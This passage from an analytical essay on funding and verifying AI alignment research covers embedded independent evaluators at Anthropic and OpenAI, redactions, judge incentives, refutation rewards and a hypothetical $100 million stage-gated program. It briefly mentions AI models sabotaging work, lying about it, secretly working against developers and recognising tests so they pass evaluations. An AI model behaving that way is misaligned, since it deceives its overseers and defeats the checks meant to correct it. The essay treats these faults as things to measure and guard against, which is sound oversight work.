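Much of the evidence about alignment needs interpretation, and AI companies hold most of it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, what it calls "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and internal tools, but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

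OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. The table compares three of the arrangements, using details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

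| Evaluator and company | Access | What the evaluator may have to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Sensitive information that Anthropic redacts |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff, for six people over four months | Confidential information, and staff statements that neither OpenAI nor other evidence confirms |
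| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Non-public information, and all results about models OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's assurance that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

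In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to its staff. She thinks access to staff matters because they tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

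METR has shown that an evaluator can disagree with the company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic prepared changes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

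The redactions are harder to dismiss. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic reasonably wanted to keep the information from competitors, but readers had to rely on METR's judgement where the evidence was open to several interpretations.

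### Whether those judges could release money

A funder might ask such a judge to decide when a research team has earned its next payment. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a reason for caution in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are any good.

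Judges with access to a company's records could still settle narrower questions, such as whether a team reported all its experiments, whether the model it tested is the one the company uses, and whether a monitor caught the attacks that auditors staged. A funder could safely tie money to those answers. But a judge who declared a method sound would be giving an opinion, however well informed, and the company might redact the reasons for it.

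Who pays the judge matters too. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for similar work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest customer for Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic itself says that pooled or government money would be better. A funder should therefore pay the judges itself and secure their access for several years, so that a company cannot drop them after an unwelcome report.

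The funder should also test its judges. It could pay a few researchers to prepare methods they know are unsound and mix these in with the real submissions. The share that passes would give a direct estimate of the false-pass rate, at least for the kinds of error the researchers thought of.

### Stopping early, paying for refutations and paying late

A stage gate works only if the funder is willing to stop. Shortly before applications closed for ARIA's specialised AI project, the program's director told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants (ARIA, 2025). The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and they did. ARIA now warns applicants to its open call that it may make no awards in a given round, so its staff have less reason to fund a weak proposal just to fill a place.

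ARIA only had to conclude that other people would do the work anyway, which is easier than concluding that a method is unsound, as most alignment funders would have to do. Teams also learn what evidence will pass a gate, and a funder who has already paid for two stages may want the third to go ahead.

Refutation rewards give outsiders a reason to look for faults that a team and its funder would prefer not to find. Since 2024, the University of Bern's ERROR program has paid reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check a published scientific paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs for errors they find. The fee for checking matters because an unclaimed reward is little evidence that the work is sound if nobody tried to earn it. If 20 people search independently and each has a 10 percent chance of finding a real flaw, there is a 12 percent chance that they all miss it. If all 20 rely on the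 same AI agent, with the same blind spots, that chance could be close to 90 percent.

The rules would have to define what counts as a refutation, for example a failure that an independent team can reproduce. They should also bar the inventors' friends and colleagues from claiming the reward. Otherwise a team could plant a flaw in its own method and share the reward with the person who reports it.

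Retroactive funding pays for work once people have seen what it was worth. In January 2024 Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, distributed 30 million of its tokens this way to 501 projects. In alignment research, it would suit testing tools, early warnings and collections of known failures, because funders can see within a few years whether other researchers used them.

Retroactive awards suit alignment methods less well, because a method that has not failed yet looks the same as a sound one. Judges may also reward whatever became popular. A method's value can remain in dispute even in hindsight, as it has for RLHF. Researchers need salaries while they work, so retroactive awards can only supplement other funding.

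### An illustration: spending $100 million

In a hypothetical program, a funder has $100 million to spend over five years on methods for reducing particular faults in AI models, such as sabotaging work or lying about it.

| Purpose | Amount | When the funder pays |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing games and a library of planted and natural flaws | $25 million | From the start, before any method is ready to test |
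| Research teams | $35 million | In three stages |
| Proofs about containment and monitoring software | $10 million | When a checker accepts the proof and attackers have tested its assumptions |
| Independent judges | $12 million | Fixed salaries, whatever they conclude |
| Refutation rewards | $10 million | A fee for each search and a bonus for each reproducible failure |
| Retroactive awards | $8 million | In the fifth year, for tools and findings that others have used |

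Twenty teams get $500,000 each for the first year. Up to ten of them then get $1 million, and up to six of those get another $2.5 million. Before starting, each team records which fault it will reduce, in which models, by how much, and what result would count against its method. At the first gate, auditors test the method on planted faults the team has never seen. At the second, they use a more capable model and some natural faults. Outsiders then try to refute the claims that remain.

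The funder also commits itself to rules for stopping:

- A team that misses its target gets three months' pay to publish what went wrong, and then its funding ends.
- A team that wants a different target has to apply again as a newcomer.
- The funder closes a line of work if AI companies are already doing it well.
- If the judges pass more than one in ten of the deliberately unsound methods, all stage payments stop until the funder has fixed the problem.
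- Money left over from closed projects goes to the library of flaws, so nobody needs to keep a weak team going in order to spend the budget.

Suppose two of the 20 methods are sound. Each gate passes 90 percent of sound methods and 30 percent of unsound ones, and 95 percent of the remaining sound methods and 40 percent of the remaining unsound ones then survive the outside attackers. On average, 1.5 sound methods and 0.65 unsound ones are left, so about 70 percent of the survivors are sound, compared with 10 percent at the start. But if three of the unsound methods pass everything because they make models better at recognising tests, only about 30 percent of the survivors are sound.

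For this reason, the funder publishes only that a method reduced a certain fault by a certain amount, in named models, on a certain date, and never that it "solved" anything. The statement lapses when developers release more capable models, and the funder withdraws it immediately if someone earns a refutation reward. Teams agree to claim nothing beyond the statement. Developers who want early access to the results agree not to use them to justify weakening their monitoring or human review, but the funder cannot bind developers who only read the published paper.

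If the judges reject 30 of the deliberately unsound methods in a row, the funder can be 95 percent confident that they pass fewer than about one in ten of that kind. In the earlier example, where trusting an unsound method does 100 times as much harm as trusting a sound one does good, they must pass fewer than about one in 2,100. To show that with the same confidence, the judges would have to reject about 6,300 unsound methods without a mistake, and the test would still cover only the kinds of error that somebody had thought to submit.
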